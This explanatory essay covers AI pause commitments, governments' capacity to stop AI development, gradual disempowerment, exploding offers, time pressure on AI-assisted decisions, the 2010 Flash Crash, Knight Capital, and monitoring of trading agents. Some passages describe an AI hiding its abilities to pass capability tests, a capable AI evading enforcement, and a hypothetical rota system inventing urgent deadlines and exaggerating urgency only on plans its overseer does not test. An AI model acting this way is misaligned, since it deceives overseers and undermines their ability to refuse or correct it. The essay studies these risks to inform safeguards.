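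Anthropic's account puts more weight on new evidence that its tests were ambiguous and governments were slow. But ambiguous tests are a reason to rewrite the thresholds; they don't by themselves make pausing a bad idea. Anthropic also says it knew in 2023 that a company acting alone might never manage the strictest safeguards, and hoped governments would be cooperating by the time it needed those safeguards. So it had made a promise it could probably keep only if others joined in.

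Competitors seem to be the most important cause. When the evidence of danger grew in the summer of 2026, Amodei began to argue for laws and coordination that would slow everyone, but he did not restore the unconditional pledge. The delays Anthropic still promises also depend on what its rivals are doing.

Anthropic's rivals OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had also signed the Seoul commitments, but Anthropic evidently did not expect them to keep such promises if the race became close. A promise that competitors do not believe gives them no reason to slow down, so the Seoul commitments could not protect Anthropic from the problem it described.

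A company can refuse to pause alone for reasons other than greed. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, supposes that a company sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it develops advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance to 60%. If slowing everyone down raised it to 90%, the company could sincerely ask for a general slowdown while refusing to stop by itself.

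Dearnaley's reasoning is valid, but every company can apply it to itself. If five developers each think they are the most careful, all five will race, even though at least four of them are wrong.

Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* reports that Anthropic wants any pause to include all the leading companies and a credible way to show that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, doubted that this was a sincere call to slow down. A company gives up nothing by asking for a condition that nobody expects to be met. The delay in November is better evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic did not wait for its rivals.

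### How governments could lose the ability to stop

Governments can bind all the companies in a country at once, so they could solve part of the problem that defeated Anthropic's pledge. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI when they decide to. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

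His plan would ban training runs that use more than a certain amount of computing power. Governments would gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new ones, restrict some research and check one another's compliance. The plan focuses on training because training is much easier to detect than use. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the finished model.

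Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose this option and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Rating | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient training; new kinds of AI; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of one; release of AI that can operate without people |
| Difficult | Chips nobody can track; chip production nobody can track; training spread across many sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
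| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitors; AI companies' influence; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |

The option could disappear quickly. He cites estimates suggesting that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. If training took equally long, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 after four years at the slow rate, or about 28 after two years at the fast rate, and no government could find every group of 28 chips.

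Society's dependence on AI is in the middle group. As the economy, the military and daily life come to rely on AI, restraint would cause larger and more visible immediate losses, even if the risks of continuing are greater. Investors will have built data centres on the assumption that models keep improving. People who are fond of an AI companion or hope for new medicines may also oppose restrictions. In Barnett's analysis, dependence and the political influence of AI companies make each other worse, though he rates that influence as reversible.

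Barnett gives no separate argument for rating dependence as difficult to reverse. The rating seems reasonable. People can relearn skills and organisations can rebuild manual procedures, but both take time, and few will do either before they have to. An election or a new law could reduce a company's influence much faster.

Barnett would let existing models keep running unless they are catastrophically dangerous, because restraint then means giving up less and is easier to defend politically. A government that refused the next generation of models would still have the current one, so hospitals would keep their rota systems and programmers their coding agents. Oregon's safety net for school budgets similarly made refusing a new budget more bearable by letting districts keep last year's funding.

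A worldwide limit on AI development would also ease much of the worry about dependence, since people could keep depending on the models they already had. A model that stops improving is a poor fallback for one army or company whose rivals keep improving theirs, but it would be a much better one if the rivals' models stopped improving too. Investors who had paid for future progress would still lose money, and patients would wait longer for treatments that better models might have found.

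This fallback is available only if governments act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. After that, they would also have to control how people use models, which would mean monitoring even small groups of chips. Deleting the dangerous model would not be enough, because nobody knows how to prove to another country that no copies remain. If governments did not trust the monitoring, they might have to switch off the chips and lose the benefits of safe models too.

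Nobody knows exactly when it will be too late, so Barnett recommends acting early. Governments could start by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places and building ways to monitor data centres, without deciding now whether to stop AI development. His argument assumes the danger is serious enough to justify these precautions, and a reader who thinks the danger is remote may not want governments to track every large collection of chips.

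### When people are no longer needed

Barnett asks whether governments will be able to refuse. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues raised a different problem, that institutions may lose their reasons to care what people want. They called this gradual disempowerment. In Mohseni's summary, states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human work and thinking, and this reason disappears once AI does that work.

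Bus drivers can win better pay by striking because the buses stop. If the buses drive themselves, the drivers can still strike, but the company loses nothing. People could similarly lose leverage over governments that no longer need their taxes or military service. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) classes this as a gradual loss of control rather than a sudden takeover by AI. It can happen even if no individual decision to automate a job is mistaken or hostile.

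One objection is that people will stay useful. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that even if AI is better at everything, its supply will be limited, so it may make economic sense to use AI for the most valuable tasks and people for the rest. Smith allows for an exception if energy can be turned directly into more AI, which might then outbid people for the energy they need. Mohseni adds that the value of people's work must also exceed the cost of what they need to live well.

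Others expect laws to protect people. Governments still pay pensioners who no longer work, partly because pensioners vote and have legal rights. This seems to be the strongest objection, since it shows that people can keep power without working. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and judges, police officers and civil servants enforce their rights. Nobody has tested whether those rights would survive if hardly anyone's work mattered and AI did most of the enforcing.

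Matthew Barnett, who did not write *The Closing Window*, argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Growth might also make a comfortable life so cheap that the AI would give up almost nothing by leaving people alone. Mohseni accepts much of this if people only want to consume and if the AI's goals can be satisfied with limited resources. But he points out that people may also want to be able to correct the AI, which even a generous income would not let them do.

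These objections make gradual disempowerment less certain, but the concern about refusal remains, because people can live very comfortably under decisions that others make and still be unable to change them.

### Committing while people still have leverage

In Mohseni's bargaining model, people have two kinds of leverage over an AI that does not care about them. The AI may depend on things they supply, such as labour and chips, or they may be able to harm it. Suppose people need 20% of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. A deal that gives them 20% is possible if the AI would lose 40% of its output without them, but not if it would lose only 10% and they could destroy another 5%.

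This leads to an argument for committing early. Suppose people now get 60 and the AI gets 40. With further development there would be 200 to share, but the AI would be strong enough to leave people only 50. People who foresee this will stop development, and both sides will miss the gains. If the AI could bind itself now to give people 80 later, it would keep 120 and both would be better off. A promise made after the AI had become stronger would reflect its greater power.

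Mohseni assumes, but does not try to prove, that AI needs people less and bargains better as it becomes more capable. He also assumes, again without trying to prove it, that people then lose more if talks fail and can do AI less harm relative to its output. People could keep their leverage if AI keeps creating tasks that only they can do. If AI remains a tool, early commitments would have to bind the company or government that controls it, because that is the other party in the bargain.

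The model also assumes that people who stop can keep the 60 they already have. That is realistic if existing AI systems keep running, as in Peter Barnett's plan. But suppose people had let their own skills fade, and stopping meant switching those systems off and being left with only 45. They would then accept the later offer of 50, and the AI would not need to promise them 80. Dependence could therefore weaken people's position before the AI became any stronger.

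Mohseni shows that if several groups can supply what an AI needs, they undercut one another and gain nothing from its dependence. Today, the concentrated chip industry gives real leverage to a handful of manufacturers and governments. Keeping the industry concentrated, as Peter Barnett recommends, would make it easier to stop AI development, but it would not give most people a say in the decision.

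Anthropic's pledge shows that a promise can fail even when it is made early. The company made the pledge long before it expected to need the strictest safeguards, and dropped it before reaching that point. An early commitment needs someone other than the party that made it to enforce it. Mohseni recognises this problem and adds that a very capable AI might find ways around the enforcement.

Developers also have to make early promises with little knowledge. Anthropic could not define its highest safety levels in 2023, and the thresholds it did define proved hard to apply. Mohseni identifies another danger in rules that stop an AI only because it is too capable. If a capable AI can hide its abilities easily enough, it does better by appearing weak in tests, whether or not it is well aligned. A developer that relied on such a rule might continue training because its tests no longer showed a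 reason to stop.

Peter Barnett's proposals require less foresight, because a government can track chips and build monitoring without knowing which future model it will want to stop. But if it could stop only its own companies while other countries carried on, it would still face the pressure that defeated Anthropic's pledge. He therefore wants the United States and China to begin talks now, before either has to decide whether to stop.

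## Exploding offers in job markets and laboratory experiments

Peter Barnett wants governments to prepare before they have to decide. A proposer who fears refusal has a reason to rush the decision instead. The plan and the approver's alternatives stay the same, but she has to answer before she can see what those alternatives are. Economists call an offer with this kind of deadline an exploding offer and have mostly studied it in hiring.

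Suppose a job-hunter has an offer worth 60 and expects one more, which is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100. If the first offer stays open, she can wait and take the better of the two, which is worth 68 on average (six times in ten she keeps the 60, and otherwise she gets an offer worth 80 on average). If the first offer expires tonight, refusing it leaves her with only the second, which is worth 50 on average, so she accepts the 60 and would have accepted even 51.

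With the deadline, she loses the option value of waiting, which is the difference between 68 and 60. The employer's chance of hiring her rises from 60% to 100%, and the employer could also have offered her less.

A job-hunter who dislikes risk will settle for even less. If her utility is the square root of an offer's value, she will accept anything above about 44. Bauer, Nagel and colleagues (2023), in *Exploding Offers, Risk Aversion and Welfare*, find that workers' risk aversion is enough to make exploding offers ubiquitous in their model. Risk-averse workers as a group do best only under a ban on these offers.

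### Judges, doctors and graduate students

In 1994 the economists Alvin Roth and Xiaolin Xing described how American judges hired law clerks. Some judges withdrew an offer if the student did not accept during the phone call, as Armstrong and Zhou (2013) recount in *Search Deterrence*. Judges sometimes hired students two years before the job began. In 2002 a large majority of federal appeals judges voted to wait a year longer before hiring.

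Niederle and Roth (2009) report in *Market Culture* that hiring did move later after the judges changed the start date, but there was a lot of cheating on the exact date, and more offers expired immediately. In a survey of students, the most common answer was that they had accepted an offer on the first permitted day. The later date did not give students much more choice.

From 1986 to the mid-1990s, a central clearing house matched doctors training in gastroenterology with hospitals a year before they started. After it collapsed, hospitals began making exploding offers almost two years ahead and hired more of their own local trainees. Many programme directors wanted the clearing house back but feared that rivals would hire the best candidates first. Debbie Proctor, who led the reform, summed up their emails as "if they cheat, then I will too".

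The profession's organisations therefore let applicants who had accepted early offers back out and enter the match. An early offer no longer reliably secured a candidate, so hospitals could wait for the match. In June 2006, 121 of the 154 eligible programmes took part, and they filled 98% of the places they offered through it.

The reformers copied this rule from American graduate schools. More than 350 universities had agreed that students did not have to answer offers before 15 April. A student pressed to answer earlier could accept, then resign by that date.

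An earlier version of *Market Culture* compared a dozen markets and found very early hiring where employers could make exploding offers and workers could not go back on an acceptance. These markets also differ in many other ways, and there are exceptions, such as the market for new economics PhDs, which has largely continued to open in winter even though many departments set short deadlines.

### Testing the rules in a laboratory

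Niederle and Roth ran an experiment with students at Harvard Business School. Each market had five firms, ranked 1 to 5 in quality, and six applicants, eventually ranked 1 to 6. A firm and the applicant it hired each earned the product of their ranks. Firms learned about applicants from three scores that arrived over nine rounds, so a firm that hired early was partly guessing at the applicant's rank.

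Some groups played with exploding offers and binding acceptances. In others, firms had to leave every offer open. In a third set of groups, firms could make exploding offers, but applicants who had accepted could withdraw for a fee of one point. Each group played 20 markets, and the results below come from the last five.

| Rules | Top two firms' final offers made with all three scores | Markets with a first lasting match after one score | Share of maximum value achieved |
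|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding offers, binding acceptance | about 20% | 71% | 93% |
| Open offers only | 88% | 0% | 96% |
| Exploding offers, right to withdraw | 90% | 30% | 98% |

(The 98% leaves out one group in which an applicant never accepted anything.)

The total loss from exploding offers was small, since even random hiring would have achieved 75%. But the best firm earned about 15% less than under the other rules, while the second-worst earned 34% to 45% more. The best applicants also lost, while a middling one gained. Mediocre employers benefited because they could hire good applicants before better employers knew how good those applicants were.

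In the experiment, nearly all employers set short deadlines, including the best, because a good firm that waited could lose its candidates to a worse one. A short deadline was therefore not a useful warning sign of a mediocre employer. AI suppliers could end up in the same position, with even the honest ones pressing customers for quick answers.

### When short deadlines backfire

Proposers seem to favor short deadlines more than they should. *Ultimatum Deadlines* (Tang, Bearden and Tsetlin, 2009) studies a game in which one player makes an offer and chooses how long it stays open, while the other searches for something better. The searcher's best strategy is to set a minimum deadline she will accept. A proposer who knew this minimum would choose it, but one who is unsure should usually allow more time.

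When people played the game, searchers on average set their minimum acceptable offer about right, and proposers tended to set deadlines that were too short. A manager who refuses to be rushed may therefore be making a good decision, and she may get an extension, since the proposer also loses if she rejects the offer.

People who accept an offer under pressure can also retaliate. *Exploding Offers Can Blow Up in More Than One Way* (Lau, Bart and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments in which the receiver could raise or lower the proposer's earnings after accepting. Many proposers still made exploding offers and earned substantially less, mainly because receivers punished them. Fewer proposers made such offers when the researchers first had them think about how the receiver might respond.

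That restraint is probably weaker when AI drafts the plan. An employee who resents being rushed can retaliate against her boss by working less hard, but a manager has no such way to retaliate against a rota system. She could complain to the office that runs it or cancel the contract, if she still has an alternative.

Some people dislike being hurried. *Shopper happy to shun ultimatum offers* (tutor2u, 2017) reports an experiment by Robert Sugden, Mengjie Wang and Daniel Zizzo in which people chose time-limited offers less often under high time pressure.

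Armstrong and Zhou show that exploding offers can be pointless for a seller even when customers are perfectly rational. In their model, a customer knows what a product is worth to her but has to leave the seller to find out what else is available. In their main example, when customers can come back and pay the same price, 20% of buyers buy without looking elsewhere. An exploding offer raises this to 100%, but the seller gains nothing because the extra customers who buy at once only replace those who would have come back. Customers end up about 6% worse off.

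The seller does better by offering a discount for buying immediately. Its profit rises by 13%, 70% of customers buy without looking elsewhere, and customers lose only about 2%. When two sellers both discourage customers from looking elsewhere, customers pay more for less suitable products, and the sellers usually lose as well.

Armstrong and Zhou also find that a deadline can arise without anyone announcing one. A customer who comes back has revealed that she found nothing better, so the seller can raise the price. If coming back also takes some effort, she won't do it, and the first offer works like an exploding one. A manager who rejects an AI supplier's terms, spends a month looking for alternatives and then returns has shown the supplier how bad her fallback is.

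Leaving an offer open can even help the proposer, because someone who already holds a decent offer is choosier about others. Zorc and Tsetlin make this point in *Deadlines, Offer Timing, and the Search for Alternatives* and recommend exploding offers only where the effect is weak.

### Real deadlines and invented ones

Some deadlines are outside the proposer's control, such as when a patient is bleeding or a court stops taking documents at five, but proposers choose to impose others. For example, the psychologist Robert Cialdini infiltrated a vacuum cleaner company that taught its sales staff to claim that company policy forbade a second visit. Hegseth's Friday deadline for Anthropic was also a choice, since the Pentagon kept using Claude for months afterwards.

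A deadline can be real even if the proposer created it. In *Exploding offers*, Armstrong and Zhou (2011) mention a photography studio that tells customers to choose their pictures that day because it destroys the negatives, and an insurer that might hold a quote for only ten days when getting another quote takes longer. Asking who could move the deadline, and what they would lose by moving it, is more useful than asking whether the deadline is real.

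Suppose an AI system drafts a hospital's rota and tells the manager she has 20 minutes to approve it because the first shift starts at six. She relies on the same system for both the plan and the time limit. The shift does start at six, but she could have had all day if the system had produced its draft that morning. Nobody has to have intended the short deadline, but if the office that runs the system notices that late drafts get fewer objections, it has little reason to run the system earlier.

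She could check when the system first had the information it needed, and confirm the deadline with someone who doesn't use the system, such as the ward sister. She could also deliberately let a few deadlines pass on plans where a delay would do little harm, and see what happens. Five random tests will expose at least one false "urgent" label about 97% of the time if half of the system's labels are false, and about 67% of the time if a fifth are. But a capable system might learn which plans she tests and exaggerate the urgency only on the others.

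### Time pressure and AI advice

The effect of a false deadline depends on how people treat AI advice when they are rushed. Researchers set the time limits in the recent experiments, so nobody has tested whether people can spot an AI system that exaggerates urgency.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. Reliance on the AI, measured from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. More experienced specialists relied on the AI less.

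The specialists abandoned correct judgements after wrong AI advice equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 cases each. Their average error in those cases was larger with the countdown, at 28 percentage points instead of 19, but with so few cases this could easily be chance. Overall, the AI made them more accurate.

Quick acceptance can also be sensible in a real emergency. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 emergency clinicians limited time to decide whether simulated patients needed life-saving treatment. The clinicians made more correct decisions with AI information and recommendations than with no AI, although some recommendations were wrong. An approver who treated every urgent request as a trick would lose this benefit.

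More time does not always help either. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) had 393 people read conflicting documents and write a reasoned decision in 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use a chatbot throughout, others only at the start, only near the end or not at all.

| Chatbot available | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
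|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

Twenty extra minutes added three to four points for people who started alone, but only about one for people who had the chatbot from the start. The differences between the groups with 30 minutes were not statistically significant on their own, though the overall pattern was. This pattern suggests that a manager with an afternoon to spend would do better to sketch her own rota before opening the AI's, while one with ten minutes would do better to start from the AI's draft.

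Earlier studies that Mastrianni and colleagues review found a similar pattern. People with little time stuck to the AI's answer when they saw it first, even when it was wrong, and to their own answer when they came up with it first.

People may also fail to wait when nothing is rushing them. Across the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice nearly eliminated participants' willingness to leave a question unanswered, though the advice was usually wrong. Paying participants for accuracy only partly reduced this effect. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people deliberated longer when more was at stake, yet tended to follow wrong AI advice more. The increase in following wrong advice was only a trend, but it is a reason to doubt that a longer deadline alone will produce more refusals.

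### Ways to buy time

Letting people withdraw after accepting seems the best remedy for invented deadlines, because it removes most of the reason to invent them. If the job-hunter can accept the 60 and later leave at a cost of 2, her position is worth about 67, almost as much as if the offer had stayed open. In Niederle and Roth's experiment, most firms kept making exploding offers even when applicants could withdraw, but the offers did little damage.

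The right to withdraw an acceptance helps only if people are willing to use it. Law students almost never go back on a promise to a judge, and clinical neuropsychologists rejected a rule allowing withdrawal as repugnant. A manager who approves an AI-drafted rota need not worry about offending the system. But she can withdraw her approval only until somebody acts on the plan, so the system should leave irreversible steps until last. Changing her mind will also disrupt nurses who have already arranged childcare around the new rota.

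Requiring offers to stay open for a minimum period can slow a market down, though it doesn't require anyone to break a promise. American hospitals tried this for trainee doctors in the 1940s. Because their places were limited, they had to make offers one after another, and waiting for each answer used up the time. A central match eventually replaced the system. An AI-drafted plan that reserves an operating theatre while a manager considers it would cause similar delays. The rule would also need an exception for emergencies, which would give proposers a reason to label ordinary plans as emergencies.

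Neither remedy helps much when the deadline is real and the action is irreversible. The approver then needs a temporary measure that commits them to little, such as hiring two agency nurses for tonight and deciding on the month's rota tomorrow. The Fed's emergency loans similarly gave policymakers time before the 2008 rescue bill reached Congress.

Some proposers will sell the extra time themselves. One kitchen company asked for a £50 deposit to hold its price. Keeping her offer of 60 open is worth up to 8 to the job-hunter, so she gains nothing by waiting if the employer charges the full 8. In Armstrong and Zhou's example, the most profitable deposit is about 30% of the price, and it leaves customers roughly 4% worse off than if they could come back for free. An approver is therefore better off arranging her own stopgap before anyone is rushing her. The stopgap also has to start quickly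 enough to be useful, which is why stock exchanges pause trading automatically.

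## The 2010 Flash Crash, Knight Capital and trading too fast to stop

An exchange's software can pause trading in a fraction of a second, before a person could finish reading the first order. Someone who starts a trading program approves thousands of orders before seeing any of them, and each one goes ahead unless somebody steps in. Decision tempo, meaning how quickly proposals arrive compared with how long a person needs to judge them, can therefore prevent an approver from refusing in time, even if they have every right to refuse and would lose little by it.

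### The sale on 6 May 2010

US share prices had been falling all day when, at 2:32 p.m. in New York, a program began selling 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, for Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund company. E-minis follow the S&P 500 share index. In a joint report, staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), later attributed what became known as the Flash Crash to this sale and an already nervous market.

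The program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how fast that made it sell. It finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size by the same company had taken more than five hours.

High-frequency traders, whose programs usually hold contracts only briefly, bought many of the first contracts and then tried to sell them, often to each other. In 14 seconds just before the low, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. All of these trades counted as volume, so the selling program sped up. A program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume sells 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 change hands. If fast traders then pass contracts around until volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, even though there are no new buyers who want to keep them.

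The Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points between 2:41 and 2:45:28 without any news to explain it, according to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016). CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange where the E-mini trades, told regulators that the E-mini's price dropped 12.75 points in the last half-second on sales of only 1,100 contracts. The gap between the best prices for buying and selling, normally 0.25 points, widened to 6.5. The exchange's software then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. After trading resumed, the price rose by more than 40 points, and by 2:55 it was back where it had been before the plunge.

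The pause covered only the futures, and some shares kept trading at absurd prices after it ended. Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and was back at $39.51 a minute later. The exchanges were able to undo some of the worst trades afterwards, cancelling more than 20,000 made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

### The dispute over causes

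Waddell & Reed denied that its trades had disrupted the market, as FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reported. Economists have since published at least three papers called *The Flash Crash*, which emphasise different causes. In one of them, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2011) found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. On this view, their programs' usual trading became harmful because market conditions had changed.

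Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* instead emphasises a breakdown in arbitrage, the practice of buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. Arbitrage normally brings buyers from other exchanges to a large seller. When it stops, the seller has to rely on whoever is trading on the same exchange. INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* suggests watching for such breakdowns, much as earthquake alarms detect the faster, weaker waves that arrive first.

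In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, or misleading other traders by placing orders he intended to cancel. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, according to his lawyers at Dechert (2020). The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that he had already spent four months in jail when a judge added a year of home detention, after prosecutors praised his help in catching other cheats.

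Sarao's plea doesn't show that his orders caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues examined every order in the E-mini market, timed to the millisecond, and found that large numbers of orders far from the current price had almost no effect on later prices. They consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and find the regulators' account consistent with the data. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* compares modern markets to nuclear power plants, where closely connected parts can turn a small event into a large accident.

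Aldrich and colleagues are less sure that the five-second pause ended the crash. Reports of trades in a large fund that follows the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, a data service began labelling them as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could trust their data again, though perhaps they could trust it only because the pause had let it catch up. The end of the big sale cannot explain the recovery, because the firm regulators singled out kept selling until 2:51.

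### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Two years later, Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, nearly destroyed itself in less than an hour. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong, in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight had once used a feature called Power Peg, which split a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped when it had traded enough shares. Knight retired the feature in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the step that counted the shares, without testing whether Power Peg would still stop when it should.

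In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. It reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven servers and missed the eighth. Knight didn't require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

From 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them, so nobody acted before the market opened at 9:30. The eighth server then began sending orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. The firm ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

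Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened. But their monitoring screen raised no alarms, didn't show the firm's limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The trades also went into an account that held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones had come from.

The technology team looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they went back to the previous version, a natural fallback after a bad update, by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers then began to malfunction like the eighth. The old software had been harmless only because nobody was sending it orders with that switch turned on, and customers' orders were now arriving with it on.

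Knight owned the system and had full authority to stop it. Disconnecting it would have lost Knight some customers' business for a morning, which was surely less than the $10 million a minute it was losing. But Knight had no procedure for halting its order router, and the SEC found that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Someone who disconnects a system on a hunch may also fear looking foolish, and a written rule would remove some of that fear.

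An automatic block could have stopped the orders much sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up that morning, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Those positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so they would have passed the limit almost at once. A limit that low might also have stopped trading on ordinary mornings. Knight did have automatic shutdowns for a few strategies elsewhere in the firm.

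### Refusals decided in advance

After the Flash Crash, CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require short pauses like its own, and uniform price limits, across all share and share-futures markets. The SEC was already working with exchanges on pauses for individual stocks, which price bands later replaced. The industry had adopted market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow fell 22.6% in a day, according to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1*. The 2010 fall was too small to set them off, and regulators later lowered the first threshold from 10% to 7%.

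| US rule | What sets it off | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | A 15-minute pause at 7% and again at 13%, except late in the day; at 20%, trading ends for the day |
| Price band | A stock's price reaches the edge of a range around its recent average | No trades outside the range, and a five-minute pause if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds |
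| Pre-trade limit | An order looks like a mistake or would take a customer or broker past a preset limit | The broker's system blocks the order |

People decide on these refusals while they are calm, and a machine carries them out. Officials who have promised not to rescue banks can change their minds in a crisis, but a circuit breaker halts trading after a 7% fall however frightened everyone is. The drawback is that it responds the same way to a faulty program and to real bad news.

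Firms also have to turn a rule into controls that work. The SEC adopted its market access rule, which requires pre-trade limits, in November 2010, and most of it was in force when Knight's system failed. Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied, without considering what would happen if its order router malfunctioned. In October 2011, it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk kept using test data after a drill. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

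The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. The fine was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost in the accident, so other brokers probably learned more from the loss than from the fine.

### Whether the halts work

A trading halt can encourage the selling it is meant to calm. Suppose a fund has to sell today, the market is down 6%, and trading may stop at 7%. The fund could lose its chance by waiting, so it sells now and pushes the market closer to the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

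The best-known example is from China in January 2016. A new circuit breaker paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market fell 5% within a quarter of an hour, and its loss reached 7% within about two minutes of reopening. Regulators suspended the system the next day, after four trading days in use. Investors were also worried that week about a weakening currency and the expected end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, so the breaker was not the only reason to sell. But the two thresholds were so close together that anyone who still wanted to sell after the first pause had good reason to hurry.

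On 24 August 2015, the S&P 500 opened about 5% lower, and exchanges applying the US price bands paused trading almost 1,300 times in fewer than 500 stocks and funds. Many of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold shares and normally trade close to the value of those shares. That morning, some traded far below it. Traders usually correct such gaps by comparing the fund with its shares, which is hard to do when some of the shares are paused and others have not opened. Each pause may have been reasonable by itself, but together they made it harder to value stocks and funds. The exchanges later changed how they reopen stocks after a pause.

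The market-wide breaker had gone off only once, in 1997, before its first serious test in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. Barhat (2020), in *Can Circuit Breakers Calm a Market Panic?*, dates the first three halts to 9, 12 and 16 March, and Shearman & Sterling's *Preparing for Market Disruption Circuit Breakers and Discretionary Trading Halts* (2020) counts four by 23 March, each after a 7% fall. The S&P 500 never reached the second threshold, though it closed about 12% down on 16 March.

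The World Federation of Exchanges concluded that these halts had eased the pressure on the market, Markets Media reported. The federation represents the exchanges that run the breakers, and its conclusion can't be tested against the same four days without halts. A 12% loss on a day with a halt doesn't prove that the halt failed either, because investors were reacting to real bad news. It was easier for a pause to work in 2010, because prices had fallen for no lasting reason and buyers needed only a moment to notice.

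Pauses in single stocks on the Tokyo exchange have helped most with rarely traded shares, and less with volatile shares during a general fall. That is slightly discouraging, since people most want a pause to work during a general fall. The case for hard limits on a single firm's orders is stronger, because a limit can block unwanted orders like Knight's without having to calm traders.

### Acts that no monitor can catch

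AI agents that trade and make payments raise the same problem for their supervisors. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, dated 22 August 2026, Nagaraj and Lee examine when monitoring an agent as it works can keep it within its limits. Both are economists in the Federal Reserve System, writing in a personal capacity.

If the agent drifts gradually into trouble, the monitor has to detect the drift and cut the agent off before it reaches its limit. Suppose the monitor checks every 10 seconds and needs five checks to confirm the drift. Raising the alarm takes about 55 seconds (the five checks plus an average wait of half an interval), and cutting the agent off takes 10 more. That total of 65 seconds is too long if the agent reaches its limit in 60. Checking every 5 seconds reduces the total to 37.5 seconds.

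Faster checks don't help against a harmful act that is instantaneous and irreversible. Nagaraj and Lee assume that the rate of such acts depends only on what the agent is able to do, not on monitoring while it runs. If the rate is λ, the chance of at least one such act in a period of length T is 1 − e^(−λT). An agent that commits one every 1,000 trading days on average has a 22% chance of committing at least one within 250 days. Adding monitors would not change that, but removing enough of the agent's powers to halve the rate would reduce the chance to about 12%.

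The mathematics is simple, and Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that almost all of the result comes from the assumption. They defend it by pointing out that the monitor learns of the act only after it has happened. They also think it explains why trading firms block oversized orders before they reach the exchange instead of looking for them afterwards.

The assumption fails if the act can still be taken back for some time after it starts. For example, a bank might hold a large payment for ten minutes or ask for a second confirmation. The monitor can then intervene if that window is longer than the time it takes to detect the problem and react. Nagaraj and Lee count such delays as prevention, because somebody has to build them into the system beforehand.

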